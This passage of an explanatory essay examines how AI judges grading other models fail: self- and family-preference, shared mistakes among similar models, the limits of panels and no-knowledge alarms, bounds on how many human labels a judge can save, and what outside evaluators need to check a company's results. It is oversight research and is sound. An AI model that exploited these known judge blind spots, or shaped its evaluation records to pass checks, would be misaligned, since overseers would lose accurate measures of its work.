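Pombal and colleagues found that judges also favour other models in their own family, so a developer may not remove the bias by switching to a sibling model it already has. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports the same tendency among judges that handle images as well as text. Within the Qwen family, nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a relative showed a preference. That result is weak evidence on its own, since twelve coin tosses give nine or more heads about 7 per cent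 of the time, but it is consistent with the finding by Pombal and colleagues.

How similar two models are seems to matter more than whether they belong to the same family. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to thousands of difficult questions without an answer key. One large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, marked with a key, the small Qwen model got 41 per cent right and the Llama model 51 per cent.

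To measure how similar two models are, Goel and colleagues started from a statistic that compares their mistakes. Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 questions right. If their mistakes are independent, they will both be right on about 81 questions and both wrong on about 1, so they will have the same result on 82. Now suppose they actually have the same result on 92. Like kappa, the similarity is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most it could be:

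(0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56.

In that case both models are wrong on 6 questions instead of 1. If one model marks the other using its own answers, it can catch only 4 of the other's 10 mistakes, whereas an independent model of the same ability would catch 9. Goel and colleagues refined the statistic to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

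All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more like them. The effect shrank but didn't disappear after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. A ranking can favour models that resemble the judge, whoever made them, even if it leaves out the judge's own model. Many public rankings leave that model out on the assumption that this solves the problem.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. This makes it harder to rely on one advanced model to check another. The researchers don't know the cause, and they used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. They also didn't show that making a judge less similar to a model would make its marks fairer, only that the two are correlated.

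### Calibrated but not independent

Calibrating the judge isn't enough to solve this problem. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and, when it grades itself, gives every answer a 90 per cent chance of being right. It is perfectly calibrated but hasn't identified a single mistake. Adding a second copy as a judge wouldn't help, because it would agree with the first about every answer. The developer can learn from calibrated scores how often a judge expects to be wrong, but also needs to know whether the judge is wrong about the same answers as the model.

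Developers often use "calibrating" to mean adjusting a judge until it matches a sample of human ratings. Wahi got most of the reference ratings for his software projects from a model adjusted this way. Every agent and judge in his system also came from one model family. He acknowledges that high agreement may therefore mean agreement with another model's opinions, and that he can't tell which of the faults he found are common to AI judges and which are specific to that family. He considers repeating the work with a different family the most valuable next step.

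Ding and colleagues point out that research agents often criticise and revise their own work, which helps them explore but doesn't guarantee that anybody has independently checked a claim, a citation or an experiment. Their survey's best examples of trustworthy results come from systems with an outside test. In FunSearch, which looks for mathematical constructions, a language model proposes programs. Another program runs and scores them without using the language model's opinion, and FunSearch keeps only those that do well.

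### Does a panel help?

Suppose three judges each accept 10 per cent of wrong answers, and a panel accepts whatever at least two of them accept. If their mistakes are independent, the panel accepts

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 per cent

of wrong answers. If they always make the same mistakes, it accepts 10 per cent, and the two extra judges are a waste of money. A more realistic case lies between these. If all three accept the same 6 per cent of wrong answers and their other mistakes are independent, the panel accepts about 6.5 per cent. Adding more judges with the same blind spot will never bring this below 6 per cent, just as a row of fuel gauges attached to one float can't reveal that the float is stuck.

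Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five judges, each from a different model family, on requirements that a program could check. The panel's majority verdicts were at least as accurate as those of any single member, and they reduced but did not eliminate self-preference. Including good judges mattered more than choosing judges from different families. This makes sense, since models from different families can still make the same mistakes, as the members of Zhou's panel did.

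When a task has no program to check the answers, researchers may use a panel of judges as the standard. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by people, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority of five models. GPT-5 rated its own performance about 4 points higher than the panel did, and the largest distortion for any judge was about 10 points, which could change the order of the leading models. This comparison can reveal that one judge is unusually generous to itself, but not a mistake that most of the panel makes. Pombal and colleagues also suggest using disagreement between judges to find criteria prone to self-preference, which can help detect the same kind of fault but would also miss mistakes that most judges share.

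### What disagreement proves

Disagreement between judges can prove that at least one of them is wrong, even without an answer key. Suppose two judges mark 100 answers as right or wrong and disagree on 40. Exactly one judge is mistaken on each of those 40. Together they made 40 mistakes on those answers, so at least one of them made 20 or more.

If two judges mark 100 answers as correct or incorrect and disagree on 40, one of them is wrong on each of those 40, but their verdicts don't show which one. On each of the other 60, the judges are either both right or both wrong, and the verdicts don't show which. Even if they had agreed on all 100, they could have been right every time or wrong every time. Adding a third judge doesn't settle the matter, because the judge who is outvoted may be the one who is right.

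Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, uses this reasoning to build an alarm. The user sets a standard for how good the judges have to be. A program then checks, for every possible number of correct answers of each kind, whether all the judges could have met the standard, given the verdicts they returned. The alarm goes off if they couldn't have met it in any of these cases. It never goes off by mistake, provided the questions have right answers, because it relies only on counting. But it can't identify which judge failed, and it doesn't go off if they all agree on a wrong answer.

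His worked example is less convincing, because his published counts don't prove its conclusion. Two graders, one of them GPT-4, compared 25 pairs of answers and picked the first answer, the second or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel says the verdicts prove that at least one grader was right less than half the time on some type of case. But if one particular grader was right about all 25 pairs, the counts imply that the other was right on 3 of the 4 pairs where the first answer was better, 10 of the 18 where the second was better, and all 3 ties. Both graders could therefore have been right more than half the time on every type of case.

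The counts do prove that at least one grader was wrong on 5 or more pairs, because the two disagreed on 9. When Corrada-Emmanuel compared their answers with the majority view of human experts, both graders had been right less than half the time on at least one type of case. The alarm is meant to detect this fault, but the graders hadn't disagreed enough to prove it.

It is also useful to have people label the answers on which judges disagree. If a person marks the 40 answers on which the first two judges disagree, and finds that one judge was right on 30 of them and the other on 10, she knows that the one got exactly 20 more of the 100 answers right than the other. She doesn't need to mark the remaining 60 to make this comparison, because the judges agreed on those and so did equally well, but without marking them she won't know whether either judge is reliable.

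### How many human labels can a judge save?

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge which is right most of the time can still rank models in the wrong order when they are better than the judge. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and gets the other 20 wrong. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. A model loses a mark whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. When both are wrong, the model gains a mark, because there are only two possible answers and so the two agree. The judge therefore gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95.

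Real cases are usually less extreme. Llama 3 70B answered 79 per cent of the questions on a large multiple-choice test correctly. When the researchers used its answers to mark the ten best models on that test, the resulting ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed.

A small number of human labels can correct the scores. Suppose the judge accepts 82 per cent of 100,000 answers. People label a random sample of 1,000 other answers and accept 90 per cent of them, while the judge accepts 80 per cent of the same sample. The judge seems to be 10 points too strict, so the corrected estimate is 92 per cent. This method gives the right result on average even if the judge is poor. Its usefulness depends on how many human labels it saves compared with using human labels alone.

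Dorner and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the share of labels saved can be at most the square of the correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 answers, and the judge gives the correct verdict on 900 of them as well. The saving depends on the judge's 100 mistakes:

| The judge's mistakes | Human labels needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
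|---|---|
| Accepts 100 wrong answers | 1,000 |
| Accepts 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones | about 800 |
| Rejects 100 right answers | about 560 |

The first judge accepts everything, so it is useless despite being right 90 per cent of the time. The last one finds every wrong answer, but half of the 200 answers it rejects are right. If the model and the judge both improve, the number in the bottom row approaches 500 but never falls below it. Dorner and colleagues proved that, in general, a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can't cut the number of human labels by more than half.

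The theorem assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that people mark a random sample of the answers, and that the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model. The last assumption makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. The theorem covers every method that treats the questions as a black box and gives the right result on average, whatever mistakes the judge makes.

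In the researchers' tests, the saving was usually well below half. With right-or-wrong verdicts, it exceeded half only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge express degrees of confidence helped a little, but not enough to exceed the limit for models better than the judge.

The limit matters most for new models, which people know least about and which may be better than any available judge. It matters much less on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit for the correction method described above rises from two times to eight times, so 1,000 labels could in principle be as useful as 8,000.

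Another way to get past the limit is to know something about the judge's mistakes in advance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of true and false positives into its estimates. A developer who already knew these rates for a new model's answers would hardly need new labels. But the rates often change from one model to the next, and checking that the old ones still apply also takes labels.

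### What an outside evaluator adds

A company that evaluates its own model usually decides which tests to run, which judge to use and which results to publish. Using a rival's model as the judge may reduce shared mistakes, but the company still makes those decisions. An outside evaluator with different motives can make them instead, but if she uses the company's own model as the judge, it will have the same blind spots as the model being tested. A useful outside evaluation needs an evaluator who is independent of the company and a judge that is independent of the model.

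An outside evaluator also needs to see more than a model's final answers, because even an expert can miss errors without the material behind them. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked an AI assistant what adding a second floor to a house would cost. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that the cost couldn't be determined from them. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When given the passages, the same judge identified a price per square foot in one of them.

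Outsiders often lack what they need to check the results of AI research agents. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems and found that 83 per cent had released their code, but only 38 per cent had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. Without these, a reader can inspect the code but can't tell whether a reported success was typical or the best of fifty attempts. Nine of the systems ran the whole cycle of proposing, testing and revising by themselves. Only one of the nine had an outside check on its results built into the cycle, and it predated the language-model systems.

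An evaluator inside the company can check more, because she can ask for records the company would never publish. She can also choose her tests after the company has finalized the model, much as the checker of a matrix product makes her random choices only after the other side has committed to an answer. If she picks the tests at random and keeps them secret, the company can't train the model to pass those particular tests.

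She still has to trust that the model she tests is the one customers will use, with the same instructions and safeguards. She also relies on the company's computers to run the model she asked for and report what it did. A cryptographic fingerprint of the model's files could show that two copies are identical, but only if she can be sure which files the company's servers are running.

Missing records are harder to detect than false ones. If a company ran 60 tests and hands over accurate logs of 40, those logs may contain no sign of the other 20. The evaluator can address this by requiring the company to register every run in advance on a system it can't edit. She then has to make sure that no model can run unregistered, which requires control over the company's machines as well as access to its files.
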